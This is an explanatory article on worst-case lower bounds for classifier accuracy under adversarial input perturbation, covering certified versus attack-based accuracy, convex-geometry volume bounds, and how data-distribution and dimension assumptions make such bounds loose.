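# Worst-case lower bounds on classifier accuracy under input perturbation, and why they are loose in practice

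## What is a lower bound on accuracy under perturbation, and when is it loose?

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Modern classifiers score well on ordinary test data, but a change to the input, called a perturbation, can make them pick the wrong class even when it is too small for a person to notice. An adversary who knows the classifier can search for such perturbations. A worst-case lower bound is a level below which the classifier's accuracy cannot fall, whatever perturbation the adversary picks within a stated size.

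A lower bound on accuracy under perturbation can come from geometric assumptions, such as how far inputs lie from the decision boundary, or from a computer-generated proof about one trained network. Either way, the bound is often far below the classifier's actual accuracy under perturbation, and the gap can have several different causes.

### Regions, boundaries and norms

A simple classifier might take two input features, x₁ and x₂, and answer "yes" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is greater than 12 and "no" otherwise. Each input is a point in a plane. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class, so this classifier has two decision regions, separated by the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12, which is the decision boundary. A neural network that reads thousands of pixel values also has decision regions and a decision boundary, but its boundary is a folded surface in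 a space with thousands of dimensions.

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and it depends on how length is measured. The L2 norm is straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives simple formulas for both distances for a linear rule like this one. At the point (2, 5), the expression 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 equals 14. Dividing 14 by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, and dividing it by 3 + 4 = 7 gives an L∞ distance of 2. Subtracting 2 from both features checks the L∞ distance, since it moves the point to (0, 3), which is on the line.

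The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make. With two features, an L2 budget lets the adversary move the input anywhere inside a disc, and an L∞ budget anywhere inside a square. For images, an L∞ budget of ε means that every pixel value may change at once, each by at most ε, so the total change can be large when there are many pixels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L∞ budget there is 8/255, and changing every number by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, while the usual L2 budget is only 0.5. A figure for accuracy under perturbation therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

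The budget assumes that changes this small don't alter the true class, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes explicit. If a perturbation turned a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that still answered "3" would be wrong. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found several competing definitions in the literature and identified the one that guarantees a genuine misclassification. Work on certificates mostly judges predictions against the original label, which is harmless while ε is small.

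### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

An input counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε when the classifier labels it correctly and its boundary distance is greater than ε. Writing f(x) for the prediction, y for the correct label and r(x) for the boundary distance:

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with f(x) = y and r(x) > ε

With no perturbation, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, but even a small perturbation can make the two very different. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and the vertical-line images are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels gets every image right. But if the brightness offset is a and the image has d pixels, every image lies at an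 L2 distance of only a√d from the boundary. For a 5-by-5 image with a = 0.02, that distance is 0.1, which an adversary can cover by shifting each pixel by 0.02. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% for any L2 budget below 0.1 and 0% for any budget of 0.1 or more.

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Göpfert and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for figures at a single budget, though they plotted error, so their curve rises where this one falls. The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises. Its height at ε is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and lie farther than ε from the boundary, so it shows how boundary distances are distributed, and a steep drop means that many inputs lie at about that distance. Göpfert and colleagues used a separate curve for boundary mass, the share of the data within ε of the boundary regardless of label. The two measures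 differ for an input deep inside the wrong region, which lowers robust accuracy at every budget but counts toward boundary mass only when ε is large.

Which of two classifiers looks better can depend on the perturbation budget ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at a range of L∞ budgets. At 1/255, a network trained on attacked examples made fewer errors than one trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss (38% against 43%). At 8/255, the first network made more errors (92% against 73%). A lower bound on accuracy at one ε may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy at other budgets.

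### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

For most networks nobody can compute boundary distances exactly. Evaluators work from two sides instead. An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the prediction to a wrong one, and accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that survive a chosen set of attacks. A certificate is a proof, for one input and one classifier, that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate reaches at least ε. The three figures always fall in the same order:

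certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The left-hand inequality holds because a proof covers every perturbation within the budget, and the right-hand one holds because a search can miss harmful perturbations. Finding one harmful perturbation proves that an input is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because the attack has tried perhaps a few hundred of the vast number the budget allows. An exact answer is infeasible to compute in general because the problem is NP-complete, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness. More searching can lower accuracy under attack but never raise it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model needs no further testing if it already looks worse after an attack that uses little compute than its rival does after one that uses much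 more.

The overestimate can be large even with respected attacks. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, supplies the ranking on a widely used public leaderboard. On one ImageNet network trained against L∞ perturbations, it left an accuracy of 20.3% at an L2 budget of 3.0, and the larger ensemble of Scionis and colleagues lowered that to 15.5%. Under L∞, where attacks have been tuned far more, the same ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on average. Neither set of attacks finds every successful perturbation, so even 15.5% is only an upper estimate.

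A table of five imaginary inputs makes the ordering concrete. All lengths are in the same norm.

| Input | Correct label? | Smallest harmful change found by attack | True boundary distance | Radius proved by certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | yes | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | yes | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| D | yes | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| E | no | – | 1.6 | – |

Clean accuracy is 80%. At ε = 1 the attack fails on B, C and D, so accuracy under attack is 60%. Only C and D lie farther than 1 from the boundary, so robust accuracy is 40%. The certificate covers only D, so certified accuracy is 20%. Someone who sees only the attack and certificate results cannot tell B from C, because both survive the attack and neither is certified, even though B is vulnerable. Li and colleagues similarly note that when a verifier returns "not verified", the input may be fragile or the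 method may be too loose to prove that it is robust.

Certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack have all been measured for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built an exact verifier and ran it on classifiers of handwritten digits until every test image had either a proof or a counterexample. For a network with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best earlier certificates guaranteed 94.18% accuracy, the true robust accuracy was 95.62%, and accuracy under a standard gradient attack was 95.89%. For a network with a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37.51%, 51.02% and 60.78%. In the second case the certified figure was 13.5 points below the true accuracy and the attack figure was nearly 10 points above it, so a gap between an attack result and a certificate may not be due entirely to the certificate.

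Comparisons are misleading when the figures use different norms, budgets or denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an attack result above the certified accuracy in every row of a table, but the attack budget is in L∞ and the certified radius is in L2. The attack figure also counts only inputs that the classifier classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure counts all inputs. In the toy table, this change of denominator alone would raise accuracy under attack from 60% to 75%. The paper describes its table as a consistency check, not a proof.

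Many papers use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under one fixed attack, a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Madry and colleagues. This figure is an upper estimate of robust accuracy as defined above, however strong the attack.

### Sound, tight, loose and vacuous

A bound is sound if it is never violated when its assumptions hold. The certified 20% in the toy example is sound. A claim of "at least 50%" at ε = 1 would be false for this classifier, even if every attack tried left its accuracy at 50% or higher.

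A lower bound is tight if the information it uses cannot guarantee a higher one. Suppose an analyst knows only that four of the five inputs are classified correctly and that their distances from the boundary average 1.25, as those of A to D do. At least one of the four must then lie farther than 1 from the boundary, because otherwise the average could not exceed 1. This gives a lower bound of 20%. The bound is tight because distances of 1, 1, 1 and 2 have the same average and leave exactly one input outside the budget. It is still loose compared with the true figure of 40%, but the analyst would need more information to improve it.

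Certificates can also be loose because the verifier, despite having access to the whole network, simplifies the calculation to finish in time. In the toy table, each proved radius is half the true distance, so certified accuracy at ε = 1 equals robust accuracy at ε = 2. This is lower than robust accuracy at ε = 1 by the share of inputs that are classified correctly and whose boundary distance lies between 1 and 2. Tjeng and colleagues found a similar gap on small digit-classification networks, where the best certified L∞ radius was on average less than half the true distance (for perturbations that change the prediction to a chosen wrong class).

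A bound is vacuous if it gives no useful information, such as "accuracy is at least 0%". The toy certificates become vacuous at ε = 1.5, although D is still classified correctly under every perturbation of that size. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) study a method that tracks a range of possible values for each number inside a network, and apply it to a two-number memory that the network updates at every step. The memory is stable, and if each input may vary by ε, its true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. The computed range after t steps has radius 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which passes 22,000ε by the fiftieth step. This range is sound but far too wide to support a useful guarantee.

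### What a bound is about, and what it rests on

In this literature, "lower bound" can refer to different quantities. A lower bound on one classifier's accuracy is a guarantee, for example that a network is right on at least 60% of inputs under every perturbation up to ε. A lower bound on the error of every classifier is a ceiling on accuracy, because it means some share of inputs must remain vulnerable however the classifier is trained. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives such ceilings from assumptions about how the data are generated. Even if the ceiling is 70%, a particular classifier's robust accuracy can be zero.

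A lower bound on boundary distance applies to a single input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives one that holds against any attack, using the largest gradient of the network near the input. Counting the correctly classified inputs whose bound is at least ε then gives a lower bound on accuracy. The theorem is valid, but the paper's score is not a certificate because it uses an estimate of the largest gradient, which can be too low and make the score too high.

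Unlike certified accuracy, a geometric bound assumes the distances from inputs to the decision boundary. It also assumes the size of the decision regions and the spread of the data, and compares volumes to turn these assumptions into an accuracy. Suppose we assume that every input in the toy table lies at least 1.2 from the boundary. With a clean accuracy of 80%, robust accuracy at ε = 1 would then also be 80%. The reasoning is valid, but the result is twice the true figure because A and B lie closer than assumed. A sound certificate can err only by underestimating robust accuracy. If the assumed minimum distance were 0.3 instead, the geometric bound would be correct but useless at ε = 1, because it would guarantee nothing.

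Certificates also have conditions. Some methods use random sampling, so their certificates hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Xie and Alanwar point out that their proofs apply to a network computed in exact arithmetic, not to the rounded version that runs on a deployed machine. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof covers only the specific inputs tested. Extending a certified accuracy to new inputs takes a statistical argument that they come from the same source as the test set. A geometric bound requires neither the network's weights nor a list of inputs, but it depends entirely on whether its assumptions about the data are right.

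## How can boundary distance and region size be turned into an accuracy bound?

We derived the geometric bound for the toy table by assuming a minimum boundary distance. We can instead assume that each decision region is wide and has a simple shape, then calculate how much of it can lie close to its edge.

Take a square with sides of length 1 and a budget of ε = 0.05. The points more than 0.05 from every side fill a smaller square with sides of 0.9, which has an area of 0.81. If inputs fall evenly over the large square, 81% of them are beyond the adversary's reach. The same reasoning works for any convex region in any number of dimensions. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

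### The shrinking argument

The inradius r of a region is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. It is also the largest boundary distance r(x) of any point x in the region, and the ball's centre c has this distance. The inner parallel body is the set of points in the region at least ε from the surface. Its volume is hard to compute for most shapes, but it always contains a shrunken copy of the region, whose volume is easy to compute.

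The proof starts with two points x and y in the region. Balls of radius r(x) around x and r(y) around y both fit inside the region. Averaging these balls with weights 1 − λ and λ gives a ball of radius (1 − λ)r(x) + λr(y), centered at the point a fraction λ of the way from x to y. Every point of this ball lies on a line segment between a point of the first ball and a point of the second, so by convexity the whole ball is inside the region. The boundary distance of its center is therefore at least (1 − λ)r(x) + λr(y).

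Next, let y be the centre c, where the boundary distance is r, and let λ = ε/r, with ε smaller than r. Moving x this far towards c gives it a boundary distance of at least

(1 − ε/r) r(x) + (ε/r) r = (1 − ε/r) r(x) + ε

which is more than ε unless x started on the surface. Moving every point of the region in this way produces a copy of the region, smaller by the factor 1 − ε/r in each direction. In d dimensions its volume is smaller by that factor raised to the power d. Points on the surface of the copy may lie exactly ε from the boundary, but they have no volume. So:

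share of the region farther than ε from its boundary ≥ (1 − ε/r)^d

Sewell (2024) makes this argument in *Simple bounds for the inradius and inner neighbourhood of a convex body*, a short note intended for use with fractals. Hernández Cifre and Saorín Gómez (2019), in *Isoperimetric relations for inner parallel bodies*, credit the central step of the argument to a 1978 doctoral thesis by Sangwine-Yager.

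### From volume to accuracy

If the data are uniform inside the region, a share of volume is also a share of inputs, and the boundary mass is at most 1 − (1 − ε/r)^d. Robust accuracy leaves out these inputs and the misclassified ones, which make up 1 − a of the data if clean accuracy is a. Subtracting both groups gives the geometric bound:

robust accuracy at ε ≥ a − [1 − (1 − ε/r)^d]

For the square and a clean accuracy of 95%, the bound is 95% − 19% = 76%. This assumes the worst case, in which none of the misclassified inputs lie in the boundary strip. If they all did, robust accuracy would be 81%.

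The sum of the clean error and the boundary mass is at most twice the robust error (one minus robust accuracy), because the robust error is at least as large as each of them. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relates its own clean-error and boundary terms by an inequality of the same form, which holds for every classifier. Any looseness beyond a factor of two must come from the estimate of the boundary mass.

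The bound rests on these assumptions:

- Every decision region is convex.
- Every decision region has an inradius of at least r, measured in the same norm as the budget, and ε is smaller than r.
- The data are uniform inside each region, though some regions may hold more of the data than others.
- The clean accuracy a refers to the same data distribution.

A linear classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest automatically satisfies the first assumption, because each of its regions is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. A neural network's boundary is folded, so its regions are not guaranteed to be convex. Real images are also far from uniformly distributed, and a real classifier's regions differ in size and may be elongated. These differences change the result and need separate treatment.

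### Shapes for which the volume bound is exact

For a ball of radius r, the points more than ε from the surface form a ball of radius r − ε, which has exactly (1 − ε/r)^d of the original volume. The fraction is the same for a cube with sides of length 2r, because removing a layer of thickness ε leaves a cube with sides of length 2r − 2ε. Sewell states that equality holds for every flat-sided convex shape whose faces all touch the largest inscribed ball. Hernández Cifre and Saorín Gómez describe the general class, called tangential bodies, whose inner parallel bodies are exact smaller copies of the original.

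The volume bound is therefore tight in the sense defined earlier. If we know only that a region is convex, has inradius r and lies in d dimensions, we cannot guarantee a larger safe share, because the region might be a cube.

The shrinking argument also works for distances other than straight-line distance. Crasta (2021), in *Anisotropic perimeter and isoperimetric quotient of inner parallel bodies*, replaces the ball with an arbitrary convex body, which covers L∞ as well as L2. For an L∞ budget, the inradius is half the side of the largest axis-aligned cube that fits inside the region. An axis-aligned cube has the same inradius in both norms and attains equality in both, whereas a round ball attains it only in L2.

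### What happens as the dimension grows

A cube with sides of length 1 has an inradius of 0.5 in every dimension, so at ε = 0.05 the factor 1 − ε/r is 0.9, and only its exponent changes with the dimension.

| Dimensions | Share guaranteed to lie farther than 0.05 from the surface | Guaranteed robust accuracy if clean accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
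| 3,072 | about 10⁻¹⁴¹ | none |

The accuracy bound is vacuous in 29 or more dimensions because a point is safe only if all of its coordinates are at least 0.05 away from both 0 and 1. Each coordinate has a 90% chance of this, so a random point in n dimensions is safe with probability 0.9^n. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point has about 307 coordinates that are too close to 0 or 1.

The same calculation applies to the 3,072-dimensional pixel cube that contains every CIFAR-10 image. At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the safe share is (1 − 16/255)^3072, or about 10⁻⁸⁶. No region inside the cube can have an inradius above 0.5, so the formula cannot guarantee a larger share for any class, even if one of the ten classes filled the whole cube. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, ε equals the largest possible inradius, so the guaranteed share is zero.

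The formula guarantees that half of the data is safe only if ε is at most about 0.69r/d. For the pixel cube, that limit is 0.00011, or roughly 1/35 of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The same guarantee at ε = 8/255 would need an inradius of about 139, but even the longest diagonal of the pixel cube is only 55 long.

### A bound from surface area

A region's surface area gives another upper limit on boundary mass. Suppose we peel a convex region from the outside in thin layers. Crasta's note recalls the standard result that the remaining volume falls at a rate equal to the remaining surface area. The surface also shrinks as the peeling goes on, because a convex body inside another convex body never has the larger surface. So a layer of thickness ε removes at most ε times the original surface area:

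boundary mass ≤ ε × surface area / volume

For the unit square, this gives 0.05 × 4 / 1 = 20%, while the true boundary mass is 19%. For a unit cube in d dimensions, the surface-to-volume ratio is 2d, so at ε = 0.05 the limit reaches 100% when d = 10. The inradius formula still guarantees that 35% of the data are safe in that case.

An inequality proved by Sewell connects the two versions:

volume / surface area ≤ r ≤ d × volume / surface area

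Equality holds on the right for cubes and balls, and very flat slabs come close to equality on the left. Substituting the inequality into the surface bound puts the limit on boundary mass between ε/r and dε/r. The surface bound is weaker than the inradius formula at the upper end of this range but far stronger at the lower end, because ε/r does not grow with the dimension.

How pessimistic can the inradius formula be? Larson (2015), in *A bound for the perimeter of inner parallel bodies*, supplies what is needed to answer this. After peeling to depth t, the remaining surface area is at least (1 − t/r)^(d−1) times the original. Adding up the layers from 0 to ε then gives a lower limit on the boundary mass:

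boundary mass ≥ (r × surface area) / (d × volume) × [1 − (1 − ε/r)^d]

Sewell's inequality puts the fraction in front between 1/d and 1, so the inradius formula overstates the boundary mass by at most a factor of d, and for cubes and balls it doesn't overstate it at all. Sewell also shows that the boundary mass is never below ε/r. For a convex region with inradius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, the safe share at ε = 8/255 could therefore be almost anywhere from 10⁻⁸⁶ to 0.94.

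Hernández Cifre and Saorín Gómez found that a lemma in Larson's proof fails for some shapes. The theorem still holds because the inner parallel body contains the shrunken copy and so has at least as much surface area. Crasta later gave a short proof that covers other norms too.

### Two classifiers with the same inradius

The formula can give the same guarantee to very different classifiers. Suppose images are distributed uniformly over the CIFAR-10 pixel cube. One classifier checks whether a single chosen pixel value is above 0.5, and another checks whether the average of all 3,072 values is. In each case, let the true labels match the classifier's output, so clean accuracy is 100%.

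Both classifiers cut the cube into two convex regions of equal volume. Each region has an L∞ inradius of 0.25, so at a budget of 8/255 the formula gives both classifiers the same lower bound on robust accuracy, (1 − 32/255)^3072, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

The single-pixel classifier is vulnerable only when the chosen value lies within 8/255 of 0.5. That happens for 6.3% of images, so its true robust accuracy is 93.7%. For the averaging classifier, an adversary can move every pixel value in the same direction and shift the average by 8/255. The average of 3,072 independent uniform values has a standard deviation of only 0.0052, so this shift is six standard deviations, and only about two images in a billion keep their classification under attack. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) proves that this averaging classifier's robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²),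 which is 92% here.

A guarantee close to zero is roughly right for the averaging classifier but far too low for the single-pixel classifier. In the single-pixel case, the bound is too low because the formula treats the outer faces of the cube as decision boundaries, although no valid image lies beyond them, and does not account for the direction of the real boundary.

The surface version can use both pieces of information. The single-pixel classifier's cut has an area of 1, and each half of the cube has a volume of 0.5. Counting only this cut as boundary gives a boundary mass of ε × 1 / 0.5 = 6.3%, which is exactly right. Under L∞, Crasta's version of surface area weights each patch of surface by its direction, with a weight of 1 for a patch that faces along one axis and √d, or about 55, for a patch that faces along the cube's diagonal. The averaging classifier's cut is only about 1.4 times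 as large as the single-pixel classifier's, but its weight of 55 puts the surface bound far above 100%.

### Why convexity is essential

The formula can be false for a non-convex region. Consider a disc of radius 1 with a straight corridor attached to it, 0.08 wide and 1,000 long. The inradius is 1, so at ε = 0.05 the formula with d = 2 implies that at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the area is farther than ε from the boundary. But every point in the corridor is within 0.04 of a wall, and the corridor makes up 96% of the area. The true share is about 3%, and a longer corridor would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

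The argument fails at the step that mixes balls. A point halfway along the corridor is 0.04 from each wall. If the region were convex, moving this point 5% of the way towards the centre of the disc would raise its boundary distance to at least 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.088. But the moved point is still in the corridor, so its boundary distance is still 0.04, and the mixed ball would stick out through the walls.

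Using surface area doesn't fix the argument either, because small holes have little surface but can put many points close to the boundary. If the unit square contains 100 evenly spaced pinholes of radius 0.001 in which the classifier gives a different answer, they add only 0.63 to the square's perimeter of 4. The surface formula would then put the boundary mass at ε = 0.05 below 24%, but more than three-quarters of the square lies within 0.05 of a pinhole. The formula fails because peeling a layer from a region with holes makes the holes larger, so the surface can grow as the volume shrinks, which never happens with a convex region.

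Sampling can estimate boundary mass even when the shape of a region is unknown. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) does this for neural networks. A small ε describes the boundary more closely but leaves too few sampled points near it for a reliable estimate. The paper also warns that sampling the whole pixel cube includes parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the task, and proposes sampling closer to the training data. The estimate doesn't require convexity, but it has sampling error and doesn't prove a lower bound.

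### Published results for uniform data

The accuracy bound derived here does not appear to have been published in exactly this form. It follows directly from Sewell's volume inequality, a result in convex geometry, and the subtraction of clean errors. Most published results that assume uniform data instead give upper bounds on robust accuracy, because they show that an attack must succeed at least a certain share of the time.

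*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) considers data spread uniformly over a decision region that is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The adversary is much weaker than the worst case, since it adds the same perturbation of length ε to every input. An input keeps its predicted class only if it is still inside the ball, so the inputs that do so fill the overlap between two balls whose centres are ε apart. This overlap fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so the fraction of inputs that keep their class is at most (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2), which is no more than exp(−dε²/8).

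In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, at most 2.1% of inputs are safe from this single fixed push. If the adversary can choose a different direction for each input, the safe share falls to 0.9^3072, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹. That figure is exact for a ball because the shrinking formula is exact for a ball. In d dimensions, the fixed push starts to make a large share of inputs unsafe when ε is around 1/√d, while the worst-case adversary needs an ε of only about 1/d.

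Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to any compact region (one that is bounded and includes its edge), whether or not it is convex. Of all regions with a given volume, a ball has the largest average overlap with shifted copies of itself, so a shift moves at least as many inputs out of any other shape on average. Shifting inputs in some fixed direction must therefore fool the classifier at least as often as calculated for a ball of the same volume.

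Diochnos and colleagues obtained a similar limit for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier has an error rate of 1%, an adversary can raise it to 50% by changing a number of bits proportional to √n. This holds for every classifier and every classification problem on such inputs.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also compares volumes, but to find the best achievable accuracy. It assumes the data are spread uniformly over all points within ε of two surfaces, one for each class. Where the two thickened surfaces overlap, no classifier can be correct for both classes, so the maximum accuracy is one minus half the overlap's share of the total volume. If they don't overlap, some decision boundary classifies every point correctly.

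## What does the assumption of uniformly distributed data do to the bound?

The shrinking argument measures volume, which is proportional to the share of inputs only when the data are spread evenly within each region. If most of the data lie far from the boundary, the bound is too low. If they are concentrated near it, the bound can exceed the true robust accuracy, which makes it invalid as a lower bound.

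### Three distributions on one interval

Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 labels every input correctly. An adversary who can shift each input by up to 0.05 can change the prediction for any input between 0.45 and 0.55. Robust accuracy is therefore one minus the share of the data in that range.

Uniform data have a density of 1 everywhere, so the strip holds 10% of them and robust accuracy is 0.90. The density 4|x − 0.5| is zero at the boundary and rises to 2 at both ends of the interval. Its average over the strip is 0.1, so the strip holds 1% of the data and robust accuracy is 0.99. The triangular density 2 − 4|x − 0.5| peaks at the boundary instead. Its average over the strip is 1.9, so the strip holds 19% of the data and robust accuracy is 0.81.

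An analyst who assumed uniform data would guarantee 0.90 in all three cases. That guarantee is nine points too low when the data are sparse near the boundary, and nine points too high, and therefore false, when they peak there. Such a peak can arise in ordinary data. If two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width whose centres are less than two standard deviations apart, the combined data are densest halfway between the centres, which is where the most accurate classifier puts its boundary.

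The inradius formula is more pessimistic here because it also treats the ends of the interval as boundaries. Each half of the interval has an inradius of 0.25, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.80. Robust accuracy under the triangular density is slightly above this bound. But a triangle half as wide, running from 0.25 to 0.75, puts 36% of the data in the strip. Robust accuracy is then 0.64, which is below 0.80, so the inradius bound fails too.

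### Capping the density

Limiting how far the data may depart from uniform repairs the bound. If the density is nowhere more than M times the uniform density, no part of a region can hold more than M times its uniform share of the data:

boundary mass ≤ M × boundary mass for uniform data

With the inradius formula, and M measured against uniform data inside each region, the geometric bound becomes:

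robust accuracy at ε ≥ a − M[1 − (1 − ε/r)^d]

Both non-uniform densities in the example reach a maximum of 2, so M = 2. If we count only the real boundary at 0.5, the guarantee for each is 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80. This bound now holds for both, but it is far too low for the data that avoid the boundary, because M doesn't depend on where the density peaks. Capping the density only inside the strip gives a more informative bound.

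| Data | True robust accuracy | Bound assuming uniform data | Bound from overall cap | Bound from cap inside the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Zero density at the boundary | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Peak at the boundary | 0.81 | 0.90 (false) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The overall cap is tight because a distribution with density 2 throughout the strip has a robust accuracy of exactly 0.80. Improving on it requires knowing how dense the data are near the boundary, which is almost the same as knowing the boundary mass.

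*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* uses a density cap in this way. It considers two classes of inputs in the unit cube and calls boundary mass the "boundary susceptibility probability". It assumes that the density lies between two positive constants, μ₋ and μ₊, everywhere in the cube. The upper constant, μ₊, serves as M because boundary mass is at most μ₊ times the volume within ε of the boundary.

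The paper doesn't assume convex regions, so it limits that volume with a different argument from the shrinking one. Its classifier divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial of limited degree in each, so the boundary cannot fold very often inside a cell. If h is the shortest side of a cell, each small cube of side h that the boundary enters adds at most a constant times εh^(d−1) to the volume. Apart from estimation error, the boundary passes only through places where the two labels are about equally likely, and the paper assumes that few inputs lie in such places. Because the density never falls below the lower constant μ₋, those places also have a small volume, which limits how many small cubes the boundary can enter.

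The paper also proves that some of the damage is unavoidable, and every worst case in that proof has uniformly distributed inputs. Uniform data always satisfy the density assumption. Any other permitted density changes the mass of a region by at most the constant factors μ₋ and μ₊, and the paper's results give the growth of error with ε only up to constant factors. The constructions can therefore keep the inputs uniform and make the problem hard through the labels alone.

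In these constructions, the more likely label depends on a single coordinate and switches along it. If a classifier gives the same answer throughout a stretch that contains a switch, it is wrong wherever the other label is more likely. If it changes its answer within the stretch, a piece at least ε/4 long is vulnerable. With uniform data, the length of a piece equals the share of inputs that fall in it, so the proof can add up the wrong and vulnerable shares across all the stretches. The proof applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

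Even with uniform data, the unavoidable increase in error over the best classifier on clean data need not shrink in proportion to the perturbation budget ε. Suppose the probability of a label changes at a limited rate from place to place, and the share of inputs for which it lies within t of one half is at most proportional to √t. In the worst case, the increase in error is then proportional to ε^(3/4). Cutting the budget by a factor of 16 cuts the increase only by a factor of 8, because a smaller budget lets the worst-case construction fit in more switches between labels. With one fixed, flat boundary, the increase would fall by the full factor of 16. Uniform data therefore don't guarantee a small boundary mass unless the boundary is also simple.

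Replacing each measurement by its rank spreads that measurement evenly from 0 to 1. The paper does this in an experiment on 569 breast-cancer cases with three measurements each, although the three together need not fill the cube evenly. Ranking also changes what the budget means. In the triangular example, moving an input from 0.45 to 0.5 moves its rank from 0.405 to 0.5, a change of 0.095. When the data avoid the boundary, the same move changes the rank by only 0.005. The uniform formula is right for a budget stated in ranks, but if an adversary alters the raw measurement, the budget in ranks varies with the input's value.

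### Uniform data in many dimensions

When data are uniform on an interval, many inputs lie in the middle of each region, but in many dimensions almost none do. In a ball of radius 1, half of a uniform sample lies within 0.29 of the surface in two dimensions, within 0.034 in 20 dimensions and within about 0.0002 in 3,072 dimensions. In d dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius t is proportional to t^(d−1), so when d is large, most of the ball's volume is in its outermost shells.

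Whether the geometric bound is useful therefore depends on the exponent. If the budget is 1% of the inradius, CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions give a guaranteed safe share of 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An exponent of 20 would give 0.99^20, or about 0.82. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the intrinsic dimension of a CIFAR-10 class is roughly 20.

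Data with such a low intrinsic dimension are very far from uniform, and the density cap works poorly for them because even a mild restriction on the data's range makes M enormous. If the data fill only the central 90% of the range of each of 3,072 coordinates, M is (1/0.9)^3072, or about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰.

Real images are far more concentrated than a uniform distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, fitted a box around each class in several image collections, with sides along the directions in which the class varies. For photographs of vegetable seeds at CIFAR-10's resolution, the average rate they report corresponds to a box with about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the volume of the pixel cube. If a class lies inside such a box, its density must somewhere be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ times the uniform density.

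The exact value of M is unreliable. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals, and new photographs could fall outside the box. But no plausible correction would make M small enough to be useful. With M this large, the repaired bound still holds but is vacuous at any perturbation budget of practical interest.

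### Why intrinsic dimension cannot replace d

If the data were spread evenly over a flat sheet of k dimensions, and the adversary could move inputs only along the sheet, the shrinking argument would work within the sheet, with exponent k. But an ordinary L2 or L∞ budget allows changes to all d coordinates, including changes that turn a natural image into one no camera would produce. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* emphasises the codimension, d − k, which is the number of independent directions leading off the sheet. A class with 20 intrinsic dimensions among 3,072 coordinates has codimension 3,052.

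One of the paper's synthetic datasets has two classes, each spread over a flat square with sides of length 20. One square is at height 0 and the other at height 2, measured along the last of d coordinates. A decision boundary at height 1 would be at a distance of 1 from every input. A boundary at height 0.01 would also classify every input correctly, but it would be only 0.01 from every input in the lower square. With this second boundary, robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.05 would be 50% if the classes are equally common.

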